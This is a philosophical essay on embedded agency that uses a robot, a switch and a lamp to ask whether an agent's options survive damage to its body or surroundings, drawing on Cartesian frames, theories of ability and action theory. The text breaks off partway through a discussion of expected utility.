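# Embedded agents and their physical basis: whether options survive the destruction of body or environment

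## The question and the terms needed to ask it

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. Humans are embedded agents, and so is a robot that plans its own movements. Most formal theories of rational choice instead describe a decision-maker who stands outside a problem, receives information about it and sends back an action. This simplification is harmless for many purposes, but it becomes a problem when something breaks, because an embedded agent acts only through physical causes, and these can also damage the agent itself.

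Three groups of researchers have reason to care what happens to such an agent's options when its body or surroundings are destroyed. Philosophers of action study what it is to be able to do something. Decision theorists study which act an agent should choose, and they usually take the list of available acts as given. A smaller group, working mostly on the theory of artificial intelligence, tries to describe an agent located inside its own world.

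### A player and a robot

The standard illustration comes from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Embedded Agents* (2018) introduced Alexei, who is playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a longer survey of the same problems, compared him with Emmy, a robot who lives inside the world she is trying to improve.

Alexei sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller. For him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he can hold the entire game in his head, so he always knows what a given game would do with a given input. Because his brain is outside the game, he still has the controller if his character dies. He also doesn't need to think about himself, and can treat himself as unchanging and indivisible.

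Emmy has no such function to work with, only an environment that contains her. The action she takes is one more fact about that environment. Since she will in the end take only one action, Demski and Garrabrant find it unclear what it even means for her to choose an action that is better than the rest. They list four marks of an agent in her position:

- It has no well-defined input and output channels. Alexei can touch the game only by pressing buttons, whereas a robot affects a room through its arm, its weight and the heat of its processor. A large enough environment may also contain copies of the agent, which would blur the channels further.
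- It is smaller than its environment, so it cannot store a complete and accurate model of it. A full model would have to include the agent too, and as MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* puts it, an agent can't fit inside its own head. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) gives the limit a formal shape. It treats the agent as an automaton running inside the environment and shows that the size of the automaton's internal state space puts some sequences of inputs and outputs beyond its reach.
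- It can reason about itself and improve itself. It may also change itself for the worse, or alter its own goals by mistake.
- It consists of the same kind of parts as the environment.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that the marks of an embedded agent overlap. For example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts to rearrange. The mark most relevant to damage is that the agent is made of the same kind of material as its environment, so the forces that break a lamp can also break a robot. In practice, according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), agents depend on their environment for resources, can be damaged by it, and become less able to pursue their goals once damaged.

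Demski and Garrabrant use the word "dualistic" for agents like Alexei, which exist outside their environment and exchange only fixed inputs and outputs with it. Their main formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that weighs all computable environments. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that AIXI's policy is "not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a clean separation of agent and environment as the typical assumption in single-agent reinforcement learning, where a system learns from reward.

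### The robot, the switch and the lamp

We can use one small example for the whole discussion. A robot stands in a room with a switch, and a wire runs from the switch to a lamp. The robot has a camera, a processor and one arm. Its goal is for the lamp to be lit, and at each moment it can either press the switch or wait. We will consider four accidents that could happen in this room.

1. Someone cuts the wire between the switch and the lamp.
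2. A falling beam tears off the robot's arm.
3. The beam crushes the robot's processor.
4. The beam crushes the robot's processor while an exact copy of it runs in another room.

Does the robot still have options? Answering this requires definitions of "agent," "option" and a few related technical terms.

An *agent* is a system that selects actions in the light of information and goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives four conditions for agency, drawn largely from earlier work in cognitive science: the system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it fails the second condition, because the push came from the ball and its operator. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022)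 proposes a causal test: roughly, a system is an agent if it would change how it acts once its actions came to have different effects. Suppose an electrician rewires the switch so that pressing it turns the lamp off. A robot that passes the test would change how it uses the switch, while a clockwork hammer that hits the switch every hour would carry on as before. The crushed processor will not adapt to anything, so by this test there may be no agent left in the room whose options could survive.

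An *option* is an act available to an agent at a given time. Decision theorists often explain this using Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases", which *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) adopts. The definition needs care even when the agent's body and environment are intact. *What are our options? (again)*, a blog post on decision theory, describes Bob, who suspects, correctly, that the button in front of him is a light switch. Because Bob is unsure, a theory of rational choice should make him consider what else might follow from pressing the button, and it cannot do that if "turning on the light by pressing the button" is already on his list of options. The robot is in Bob's position whenever it cannot see the wire. Pressing and waiting are reasonable candidates for its options, and the lighting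 of the lamp is better treated as a possible consequence.

### Actions on a list and actions that matter

The *action set* is the list of actions that a formal model assigns to the agent, whether or not they make a difference. The robot's action set contains press and wait. An action in the set is an *effective option* if choosing it changes what happens, compared with choosing some other action in the set.

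Garrabrant and colleagues supply a convenient way to write this down. A Cartesian frame, in their terminology, consists of a set *A* of acts, a set *E* of states that the environment might be in, and a function that takes one of each and returns a possible world, the outcome. If *a* is an act and *e* a state, they write the outcome as *a · e*. Laid out as a table, the robot's situation looks like this:

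| | wire whole | wire cut |
|---|---|---|
| press | lamp lit | lamp dark |
| wait | lamp dark | lamp dark |

In a given state *e*, an action *a* is an effective option if the set contains another action *a′* such that *a · e* and *a′ · e* differ. Pressing and waiting are both effective while the wire is intact, because they lead to different results, but neither is effective once the wire is cut.

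Garrabrant and colleagues also merge any two rows that agree in every column, because they count them as the same act so far as the agent is concerned. The rows above differ in the first column, so they stay separate. But if we remove that column because someone has already cut the wire, the rows become identical. A modeller may still list "press" and "wait" as two entries in the action set, but the merged table has a single row.

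This result depends on how finely the table describes the outcomes. Suppose each entry records the position of the switch as well as the state of the lamp. With the wire cut, pressing now gives "switch down, lamp dark" and waiting gives "switch up, lamp dark", so the rows differ again and pressing counts as effective. Garrabrant and colleagues allow for this with a function that maps detailed worlds to coarser ones, so two acts that differ in the detailed description may coincide in the coarse one. An action is therefore effective only with respect to some outcome. For a robot whose goal is light, the relevant outcome is the state of the lamp. The distinction also applies to the second accident, where the processor may still send a current towards the missing arm and so change something, even if only the temperature of a broken motor.

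### Policies and boundaries

An agent usually has to choose between pressing and waiting more than once. A *policy* covers all of these choices by assigning an action to every history the agent might have observed. "Press if the camera last showed darkness, otherwise wait" is a policy. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent itself as a mapping from histories to actions, with an element of chance allowed. The agent and its environment share an interface, which consists of a finite set of possible actions and a finite set of possible observations, and they interact by exchanging actions and observations.

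Two features of this definition matter for the accidents. First, a policy covers histories that never occur. The robot's rule has an entry for darkness after the wire is cut, even if nobody ever cuts it. The rule is also a mathematical object, so a beam can crush the device that computes it but not the rule itself. Anyone who identifies the agent with its policy has therefore already settled a good deal about what destruction can do to the agent. Second, the definition is symmetrical. Swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent, so the mathematics does not determine which side is the robot and which is the room.

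The *boundary* is the line a modeller draws between the agent and its environment. Abel and colleagues recall Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of how the person acts and observes, or one of the things the person acts on and observes. Abel and colleagues also report a similar choice in machine learning. When a learning program passes its observations through a neural network, a modeller may count every layer of the network as part of the agent, or only the last few, and the choice can change quantities such as the optimal policy.

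In the robot example, we can draw the line between agent and environment in at least three places. If the agent is only the processor, the arm is part of the environment, and losing the arm, like losing the wire, breaks the connection between the agent's output and the lamp. If the agent is the processor and the arm, the beam has injured the agent itself. If the agent includes the program wherever it runs, the copy in the other room is also part of the agent, and the beam has destroyed only some of it. So "body or surroundings" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a boundary.

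Abel and colleagues call choices of this kind arbitrary. They conclude that any judgement about a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference, though they describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Even if they are right, that doesn't make every answer about the robot's options arbitrary, because once the wire is cut, pressing the switch does not light the lamp, wherever one draws the boundary.

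### Four things the question can ask

"Does it still have options?" may be a question about the model, namely whether press and wait remain in the action set. A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for passing from one state to the next. As Miles (2021) explains in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, a master's thesis in computer science, such a model typically permits every action in every state, and an action that makes no sense in some state has no effect there. So "press" stays in the action set after the loss of the wire, and after the loss of the arm as well. Miles thinks this convention distorts the problem. He points out that standard reinforcement learning fully applies only where nothing can destroy the agent or change its actuators (the parts it acts with), and he proposes a model in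 which agents can lose their actuators and can cease to exist. An action's presence in the set may therefore reflect little more than the modeller's choice of convention.

The same words may instead be used to ask about the agent's ability, meaning what it is competent to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), in its 2025 revision, illustrates the main distinction with a trained tennis player. Miles from any court and without a racket, she keeps the general ability to serve. Standing at the service line with racket and ball, she has the specific ability too, and the entry describes serving as one of her options. Far from the court, she lacked opportunity, the outside conditions that exercising an ability requires. A cut wire seems to deprive the robot of opportunity, as a missing racket does the player. An arm is harder to classify, because it is both equipment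 the robot needs for pressing and part of the robot.

A third question is whether the agent still has effective options, meaning whether any action would still make a difference. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, which presents the framework as an attempt to understand "what agents' options are", gives an example that separates this question from the one about the action set. An agent can see the weather and decides whether to carry an umbrella. It has four policies: always carry it, never carry it, carry it only in rain, or carry it only in sun. The example adds a third possible environment, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. In that environment, all four policies lead to the same world.

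In the framework, a fact is controllable if one choice guarantees it and another rules it out, each regardless of what the environment does. In *Cartesian Frames*, the slides of a talk, Garrabrant (2020) works through the table and finds that the agent controls nothing, even though four policies remain in the set. Any fact the agent could guarantee must also hold in the meteor world, and then no choice can rule it out. This standard is severe, since the possibility of a meteor leaves the agent with no controllable facts even when no meteor falls. The test for effective options is milder because it depends only on the environment's actual state.

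Finally, the question may be whether the agent's algorithm, the procedure by which it decides, still determines anything elsewhere. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes that a decision is the choice of an output for a fixed mathematical function, not of a physical act. On that view, it is natural to look for the robot's influence wherever the same function is computed, including the room with the copy.

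The case of the cut wire shows that these are separate questions. "Press" is still on the list and the robot can press switches as well as before, but no choice it makes will light the lamp. In the case of the crushed processors, the wreckage in the robot's room is the same whether or not a copy is running next door, so anyone who thinks the copy gives the robot options must find them outside that room.

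## Ability, opportunity and what destruction takes away

Philosophers of action have studied at length what it takes to be able to do something, mostly to find out whether people have free will. Their distinctions are also useful for thinking about damage, because they separate the different things an agent can lose in an accident.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. Like other powers, it can exist without being exercised. A glass is fragile before it breaks, and a person is able to raise her arm while it hangs at her side. But abilities belong to agents, so the glass has only dispositions. If a crushed processor is no longer an agent, its wreckage may be brittle or flammable, but it has no abilities. Under this definition, we also have to say which action an agent is able to perform. With the wire cut, the robot is able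 to press the switch but not to light the lamp.

### Skill, body and surroundings

The tennis player far from any court lacked only a racket, a ball and a place to play. But a specific ability can take more than a general ability and an opportunity, as an example from Clarke's *I Didn't Think of That* shows. The guitarist Richard Thompson has a general ability to play, made up of competence, know-how, strength and agility. When no guitar is available, he has no opportunity, so he lacks the specific ability to play there and then. He also lacks it when he is sound asleep next to a guitar, because a specific ability depends on the agent's own condition, while opportunity is mostly a matter of the surroundings. Clarke equates specific ability with what the philosopher J. L. Austin called the "all-in" sense of "can", which requires both ability and opportunity here and now. An option in the ordinary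 sense requires at least a specific ability.

Kadri Vihvelin's book *Causes, Laws, and Free Will* (2013) distinguishes two kinds of ability in a way that suits cases of damage better. An agent with a *narrow ability* has the skills to do something and the psychological and physical capacity to use them. An agent with a *wide ability* also has the means and the opportunity, with nothing external in the way. Franklin's review of the book illustrates the difference with two cyclists. One breaks both legs, keeping the skill of riding but losing the narrow ability. The other is in excellent health but has no bicycle within hundreds of miles, so she has the narrow ability but not the wide one.

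Vihvelin also offers a test, which Clarke, in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, quotes: two people who are exactly alike internally, and live under the same laws of nature, have exactly the same narrow abilities. Suppose we put two identical robots in identical rooms and cut the wire in one room. The robots are still exactly alike, so the cut can have removed only a wide ability. If we then tear the arm off one of them, they are no longer alike, and the damaged robot has lost part of what it takes to press a switch. The three accidents therefore take away different things:

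| | know-how | narrow ability to press | wide ability to press | wide ability to light the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wire cut | kept | kept | kept | lost |
| arm torn off | kept | lost | lost | lost |
| processor crushed | lost | lost | lost | lost |

The table lists know-how rather than general ability because philosophers disagree about whether a lasting injury removes general ability. Vihvelin says that an accomplished pianist with broken fingers has not forgotten how to play, and she counts that skill as enough for a general ability. Broken fingers heal, however, so this example does not settle the question for lasting injuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a retired ski instructor who can no longer ski down a slope but could still teach others to ski. Some philosophers conclude that know-how can outlast ability. Others reply that he keeps the ability in one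 sense, because he would succeed in circumstances that no longer hold. The same dispute applies to the armless robot, but it matters little here because everyone agrees that neither the instructor nor the robot can perform the action now.

The entries for the torn arm assume that the arm is part of the agent. If the agent is the processor alone, the missing arm counts as a missing opportunity. In the fourth accident, if the copy in the other room has an arm of its own, it has every narrow ability that the original had, by Vihvelin's test. Those abilities belong to the original robot only if it and the copy count as one agent.

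Damage can also take away knowledge while leaving the body intact. In *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, Vranas (2018) considers a person who has forgotten the combination of her safe and cannot find it out. She can dial any ten digits, including the right ones, but she cannot open the safe without forcing it. A robot would be in a similar position if a fault erased its record of which of a thousand switches controlled a lamp. It could press any of them, but it would light the lamp at the first attempt only by luck.

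Some losses are temporary because the agent can repair them. In Clarke's example, you need a ladder beneath a light bulb to change it. The ladder is leaning against the wall, but you have time to move it, so you are still able to change the bulb within the next minute. By the same reasoning, a robot with spare wire and enough time is still able to light the lamp within ten minutes, though not within the next second. Replacing a lost arm is harder, since the robot would normally use its arm to do it. A robot with a crushed processor cannot begin any repair, so it will regain its abilities only if somebody else restores them.

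### What would happen if the agent tried

So far we have relied on examples to tell us who is able to do what. The best-known attempt at a definition is the *conditional analysis*:

*S* has the ability to do *A* if and only if *S* would do *A* if *S* tried to do *A*.

We can say that the robot tries to press the switch when its processor selects pressing and sends the command. The analysis then gives sensible answers about the wire and the arm. The robot would fail if it tried to light the lamp with the wire cut, or if it tried to press the switch without an arm.

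The conditional analysis of ability has trouble with agents that cannot try. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) discuss the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's example of Betty, a coma patient who cannot raise her arm. According to the standard theory of conditionals, whether she would raise it if she tried depends on what happens in the situation most like the real one in which she tries. Nobody in a coma tries to do anything, so in that situation Betty is awake, and she raises her arm because nothing is wrong with it. The conditional is therefore true, and the analysis wrongly implies that she is able to raise her arm.

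The conditional analysis looks even stranger when the beam crushes the robot's processor. The robot can try to press the switch only if its processor works, so the closest situation in which it tries is one where the beam missed. In that situation the arm and the switch are intact, and the robot presses. The analysis therefore implies that the robot that lost its processor is able to press the switch and the robot that lost its arm is not, even though losing the processor is the greater destruction.

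A defender could answer that only agents have abilities and that the crushed robot is no longer an agent. This answer covers destruction but not unconsciousness. Suppose the beam only knocks out the power supply. The processor is undamaged and its program is still in memory, so it is much less clear that the agent has ceased to exist. But the robot cannot try to do anything while the power is off, and the analysis still implies that it has the ability to press.

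Keith Lehrer's 1968 objection to the conditional analysis involves a conscious agent. A man has a bowl of candy in front of him and a pathological aversion to the red pieces, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would have taken a red one if he had chosen to, but he cannot make that choice and so cannot touch one. Vihvelin replies that the man's disability is of the will and not of the body. He cannot choose to take the candy, but he keeps the ability to take it as a result of choosing to. Clarke finds this hard to reconcile with Vihvelin's own definition, in which a narrow ability includes the psychological capacity to use one's skills.

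The analysis also denies abilities to agents who seem to have them. When a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, yet she surely has the ability to make such putts. One reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the analysis covers only specific abilities, and she lacked the specific ability on that occasion. Vetter and Jaster object that, on this view, nobody could ever fail at something they had the specific ability to do. If a coin slipped from your fingers, for example, you would have lacked the specific ability to pick it up.

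Several philosophers have tried to repair the conditional. Donald Davidson replaced trying with having beliefs and desires that would make the action reasonable, but Lehrer's man cannot have the desire either. A more recent proposal, the "act conditional analysis" of Mandelkern and colleagues (2017), requires that some *practically available* action exist such that, if the agent tries to do it, the agent does *A*. This gives the right answer for the robot without power, because no action is practically available to it. But practical availability is very close to the notion that needed explaining, and Mandelkern and colleagues do not try to reduce it to anything else. Kearl and Wallace think even the best conditional theories have this fault, because they take for granted an ability to perform basic actions, the ones from which an agent builds all the others. This gap is serious for a damaged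 agent, since the damage may have removed that ability.

### Masks, finks and the dispositional reply

Dispositions are difficult to define this way too. A fragile glass packed in styrofoam would not break if struck, so "fragile" cannot simply mean "would break if struck". Philosophers call the packing a *mask* because it blocks the disposition without removing it. A *fink* removes the disposition at the moment of the test. For example, a live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when somebody touches it, but a safety device may cut the current as soon as anyone does.

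New dispositionalists, among them Vihvelin, Michael Fara and Michael Smith, argue that if simple conditionals fail for fragility too, their failure is not a special problem for abilities, and an ability may just be a disposition to do something when one tries. This view deals well with the cut wire. The robot is still disposed to light lamps by pressing switches, and the cut masks that disposition as the styrofoam masks the fragility of the glass. The view also deals well with a drunk gymnast, who keeps her general ability to do a handstand although she would fall over if she tried one now.

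To cope with finks, Vihvelin adapts a formula from David Lewis. Roughly, an agent has a narrow ability at time *t* if it has some internal property at *t* that, together with its trying, would cause it to act in a large enough share of test cases, with nothing further needed from the agent. In these cases, the surroundings are suitable, the agent tries to act, and it keeps the property until some later time *t′*. Because the agent keeps the property, a fink cannot spoil the test.

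The clause is also a weakness when an agent's own actions can damage its body. Clarke describes Sam, whose arm is in good order except for a loose bundle of nerves leading to his shoulder. If he tried to raise his arm, the nerves would disconnect and the arm would stay down. But they are connected now, and if they stayed connected he would succeed, so Vihvelin's formula seems to give him the narrow ability to raise his arm. Clarke finds the same flaw with a soft-boiled egg. It would bounce off the floor if it kept its shape on landing, so the formula seems to imply that it is disposed to bounce. The robot would have Sam's problem if one of its cables snapped whenever the motor started. To call this robot able to press, we would have to assume that its body survives the attempt, which is what is in doubt.

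A disposition needs some mechanism inside the agent to support it, so the dispositional account easily explains why an agent loses its abilities when its processor is fully crushed. The account is harder to apply when the processor has merely lost power, or when a coma leaves Betty's mechanisms intact and only prevents her from trying. Fara argues that nothing can be disposed to react to a condition it cannot be in. A rubber ball nailed to a wall cannot fall to the floor, so in his view it has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Clarke objected that a nail could then take away a ball's bounciness without changing the rubber.

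Vihvelin's own answer is that some abilities are bundles of dispositions. Betty may keep the disposition to raise her arm when she tries, and in some conversations that is all we mean by saying that she can raise it. But she lacks the ability to choose, on the basis of reasons, to raise it, which consists of further dispositions to form intentions and to reason. Vetter and Jaster reply that the coma could also leave the mechanisms behind these further dispositions intact and only deprive them of input. Their example is Betty adding 279 and 315 in her head. The mechanisms that lead from one mental state to the next are intact, but the coma prevents her from having any mental states, so there is a perfectly good sense in which she cannot do the sum. They conclude that an agent with an ability must be able to start the action, and that having the mechanism isn't enough.

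This objection seems right, and it also counts against some revisions of the theory. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), for instance, no longer require the agent's own trying to trigger an ability, but the trigger must still include some psychological state, which the coma would also block. Franklin finds a related gap in Vihvelin's account of wide ability, where something counts as an obstacle only if the agent would try and fail in its presence. Suppose that a device in the robot's room cuts the power whenever the processor is about to select pressing. The robot never tries, so it never tries and fails, and the device doesn't count as an obstacle under this definition. Franklin thinks that whatever makes trying impossible is clearly an obstacle.

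To have options, an agent needs a working mechanism and the capacity to set it going. A robot without power has the mechanism but not the capacity, so it has no options now, though it will have them again as soon as someone restores the power. A robot with a crushed processor has neither, so someone would have to rebuild it before it could have options.

### Able today to act tomorrow

An ability involves two times, when the agent has it and when the agent would act. Smith (1976), in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, dates obligations in the same way. On Tuesday night, a teacher may be obliged to give her students a list on Wednesday, but by Wednesday she may no longer be obliged to give it to them that day. For abilities, we can write "*S* is able at *t₁* to do *A* at *t₂*", where *t₂* is no earlier than *t₁*.

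Vranas gives an example in which an injury takes away an ability before the time to use it. In the afternoon you are able to run in tomorrow's marathon. At five o'clock an accident paralyses you, and in the evening you are no longer able to run in it. The date of the race is the same in both cases, but the time at which you are said to have the ability differs. Destruction works in the same way. At noon the robot is able to press the switch at eight in the evening, but if the beam crushes its processor at five, it loses that ability from then on.

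Vranas argues that you can have an ability now to act in the future. One might object that "you can run tomorrow" means only that, as far as we know, you will be able to run when tomorrow comes. He answers that even scratching your nose "now" takes a few nanoseconds, so an ability to do it now is already an ability to act slightly later, and he sees no reason why you couldn't also have an ability now to act a day later. He also denies that you must still have the ability when the time to act arrives. Suppose you could scratch your nose at noon tomorrow but don't. A nanosecond before noon, it is too late for your hand to get there, so you have lost the ability by then, but this doesn't show that you lack it today.

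The argument allows that an agent may be able today to do something tomorrow that it will not live to do, but it doesn't settle whether every agent that will not live to act has the ability. Clarke's ladder suggests that the agent must also be able to supply any missing thing that the action requires. Pressing the switch at eight requires a working processor, which the robot won't have by then. If the robot could see the beam sagging and move aside, it could supply what is missing, and it is natural to say at noon that it can press at eight. If nothing it could do would save it, a necessary condition is missing and out of its reach, as the ladder would be if you had no way to move it. We may then prefer to say that the robot was never able, in the all-in sense, to press at eight, although it had a narrow ability at noon and no one knew that its destruction was already unavoidable. Vranas's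 example leaves open whether the runner could have avoided the accident.

### The posted letter

Distinguishing the time when an agent has an ability from the time when its result occurs also helps with cases in which an agent seems to act after its own destruction. A woman posts a letter on Monday and dies on Tuesday. On Wednesday her brother reads the letter and changes his plans. She has made a difference to what happens on Wednesday, even though she no longer has any options. On Monday she was able to have her brother read the letter two days later, and she exercised that ability by posting it.

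Vranas calls a proposition *settled* at a time if the history of the world up to and including that time logically entails it. Leaving backward causation aside, nobody can make a proposition true once it is settled. By Tuesday it is settled that she posted the letter, but not that the letter will arrive. Its arrival now depends on the postman, who may lose it, and no longer on her. An effect can therefore remain unsettled after the agent's death, even though the agent can no longer influence it.

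The robot can do something similar by setting a timer at noon to close the switch at eight. At five the beam crushes its processor, but the lamp still lights at eight because of what the robot did at noon. If the robot had instead left behind a machine that watched the room and decided for itself whether to light the lamp, the machine, not the robot, would be the agent with options at eight.

*Ability and the Past* defends the principle that ordinary agents, those who do not travel backwards in time, always lack the ability to do otherwise in the past. It adds that another kind of agent could have an ability to act in the past, and argues that neither the conditional analysis nor the dispositional account fully satisfies both principles. If the woman had tried on Monday to keep the letter, she would have kept it. This is still true on Tuesday, but it does not give her the ability on Tuesday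 to have kept the letter. A conditional definition that doesn't specify when she has the ability could suggest that it does.

### Acts that destroy the agent

Sometimes an agent's own act destroys it. Suppose a wooden prop holds up the beam, and the robot's arm can pull the prop away. If the robot pulls it, the beam falls on the processor. Before then, pulling the prop is an option like any other, because the robot has the skill and a working arm, the prop is within reach, and the robot can leave it in place. The act also makes a difference, and a larger one than most, because it removes every later option, including any chance to undo it.

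An act that destroys the agent is different from an attempt that destroys the agent before the act is complete. If the beam falls only after the prop has come away, the robot has pulled the prop, and its body lasted as long as the act required. But if the beam falls as soon as the motor starts, before the arm has moved, the robot cannot pull the prop, for the same reason that Sam cannot raise his arm. It can start the motor and so bring down the beam, but that is a different act.

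Longer acts can fall between these two cases. If the first press of a switch will bring down the beam, the robot is able to press it once but not ten times, even though each press is of a kind it has often done before. When it considers at noon what it can do by evening, it cannot assume that it could do everything it is able to do at noon, one thing after another.

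## Whether acting requires a body, and what kind of thing an option is

So far we have assumed that the robot acts by moving its arm. If every action is a movement of the agent's body, an agent that loses its whole body loses all its options. But if an action is basically something mental, such as a decision or an attempt, some options might survive any injury that spares the processor.

### The argument that every action is a bodily movement

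Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument for the first view in 1971. Fink (2011), in *Are all Actions Movements of the Agent's Body?*, sets it out as two premises:

1. Every primitive action is a movement of the agent's body. (A primitive action is one that the agent does not perform by doing something else.)
2. Every action is primitive.

It follows that every action is a movement of the agent's body. An agent without a body has nothing to move, so it apparently cannot act.

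Davidson holds that "the robot moves its arm", "it presses the switch" and "it lights the lamp" are three descriptions of one action. This offers an answer to the objection that the second premise is false because the robot lights the lamp by pressing the switch, and presses the switch by moving its arm. Joel Feinberg and Arthur Danto held instead that a simple action, such as moving your arm, causes a further action, such as opening a door. Fink objects that moving your arm is already enough to make the door open, so no further action is needed. Davidson's example is a queen who kills the king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she does nothing more, and the poison kills him. "She moved her hand" and "she killed the king" therefore describe the same action, the second by mentioning one of its effects.

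This account also fits the robot that set a timer at noon and lost its processor at five. The robot's action ended at noon, although nobody could truthfully call it lighting the lamp until the lamp came on at eight.

The first premise is easier to attack. Before your arm can rise, your brain has to send a signal and your muscles have to contract. James Montmarquet argued that the primitive action must then be bringing about these inner events. On his view, the rising of the arm is only an effect, so no action is a bodily movement. Fink replies with Jennifer Hornsby's distinction between "I moved my arm", which means that I caused my arm to move, and "my arm moved", which reports only the motion. Fink takes Davidson to mean that every action is a moving in the first sense, so an event inside the agent can be an action as long as it makes the body move.

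Fink's defence has the odd result that whether a robot did anything at all can depend on whether its arm is still attached. Suppose the processor sends the same command twice, once before the beam tears off the arm and once after. The first command moves the arm, so the robot has acted. The second is the same kind of inner event, but it moves nothing, so under the thesis there is no action to attribute to the robot.

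Davidson wanted readers to interpret "bodily movement" generously, to include standing still and even mental acts such as deciding and computing. On this reading, a processor alone on a table would "move" whenever it made a decision, and the only body it would need is the hardware that makes the decision. The argument therefore does not show that an agent needs limbs.

### Acting through other bodies

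Other philosophers have used the strict reading to argue that groups, such as companies, cannot be agents because they have no bodies of their own. In *Agency and Embodiment*, Himmelreich calls this reading the Embodiment View and divides it into three claims: the agent must perform the action herself, her body must move when she performs it, and "her body" means her biological body. He tests the view only on *overt* actions, such as shutting a door. Mental actions, such as adding numbers, and omissions, such as staying away from a meeting, plainly don't require the agent to move.

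In Himmelreich's counterexample, Jim wants to break the window of a garden shed. Instead of throwing a stone, he uses a brain–machine interface to fire a ball-shooting machine. Himmelreich argues that if breaking the window with a stone is an action, so is breaking it with the machine. Every action has an agent, and every agent has mental states. The machine has none, so the agent must be Jim, whose biological body does not move. One might object that Jim had to move to load the machine, but Himmelreich answers that loading it was a separate act of preparation, after which Jim could still have decided not to fire.

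Giving up the three claims one at a time leads to three kinds of action. Examples are a spokesperson delivering a statement for a president, a pilot controlling a drone, and a paraplegic man controlling an artificial body that he experiences as his own.

| | agent | who performs the action | what moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| proxy action | president | spokesperson | spokesperson's body |
| extended action | pilot | pilot | drone |
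| extended movement | paraplegic man | paraplegic man | artificial body, which counts as his |

Something still moves in every row of the table, so Himmelreich's examples do not rule out the weaker requirement that an overt action needs some body or device to move on the agent's behalf. This body or device need not be biological or attached to the agent. Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, a master's thesis in logic, defends a requirement of similar strength, that an agent must be able to sense and manipulate the world it inhabits, even if that world is as limited as a simple game.

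Under the weaker requirement, the robot that has lost its arm can still light the lamp if it has a radio link to another machine that can press the switch. The robot with a crushed processor cannot light it, even in a room full of working arms and drones, because no agent is left to direct them.

### Trying as the basic act

Some philosophers analyse actions as mental events that come before any movement, such as tryings or volitions (acts of will). Himmelreich lists H. A. Prichard, Brian O'Shaughnessy and Hornsby among them, and says that his argument does not apply to them. David Hume similarly describes the motion of the body as following "upon the command of the will", in a passage that George quotes beside Davidson's conclusion in *Action, Behavior, and Bodily Movement*.

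The standard example, which William James reports in *The Principles of Psychology, Volume 2*, is a patient of the physician Landry who had no feeling in one limb. When he set out to move it while somebody held it still, he believed that he had moved it. He was wrong, but he had done something other than lie idle, and it is natural to say that he tried. A volition theorist can then argue that he would have done exactly the same if nobody had held the limb, and that it would have moved. If so, trying is present in successful actions as well as failed ones, and the movement is just its usual effect.

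The case clearly shows that a person can try to move without moving. It is weaker evidence that every ordinary movement begins with a separate act of trying. The patient's mistake may show only that he lacked the sensations we normally use to tell whether a limb has moved, and an opponent can say that we speak of "trying" mainly when something goes wrong.

In *Action and Trying*, McGinn sets out a bold version of the volition view and then questions it. On this version, there is no sharp line between the body and its clothing, tools and machines, so perhaps the only division that matters is between the will and everything else. McGinn objects to the idea that we only ever try to move our bodies, since we also try to fix things, go places and find love.

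If trying is the basic act, a robot that has lost its arm without detecting the loss is like Landry's patient. It performs the same basic act as before when it sends the usual command, but it could not even try if its processor were crushed.

### Hedden's proposal that options are decisions

Decision theorists need a list of options to rank, but their theories do not say what belongs on it. *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, describes philosophical work on this question as scarce. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, offers one of the more developed answers. His subject is what an agent ought to do in light of its own beliefs. If you have good reason to think that some pills are painkillers, then in this sense you ought to give them to a friend with a headache, even if they are really rat poison. Hedden sets three requirements:

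- If something is an option for an agent, the agent is able to do it.
- If something is an option for an agent, the agent believes that it is able to do it.
- Agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

The second requirement comes from the case of Jane, a hiker who reaches a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and that would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for not fording it. The third requirement comes from Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs and desires but is unable to ford her own creek. If the two women had different options, neither would be in a position to know what her options were.

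Hedden uses Jane's case to argue against the simpler view that options are whatever an agent is able to do. He attributes this view to Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis, but Schwarz, who wrote the blog post about Bob and the light switch, thinks this attribution is wrong.

Expected utility shows in numbers what goes wrong when, as in Bob's case, the list includes an act that the agent is not sure of performing. The expected utility of an act *A* is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes *Oᵢ*, each weighted by the agent's probability for that outcome given *A*:

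*EU(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | A) · U(Oᵢ)*

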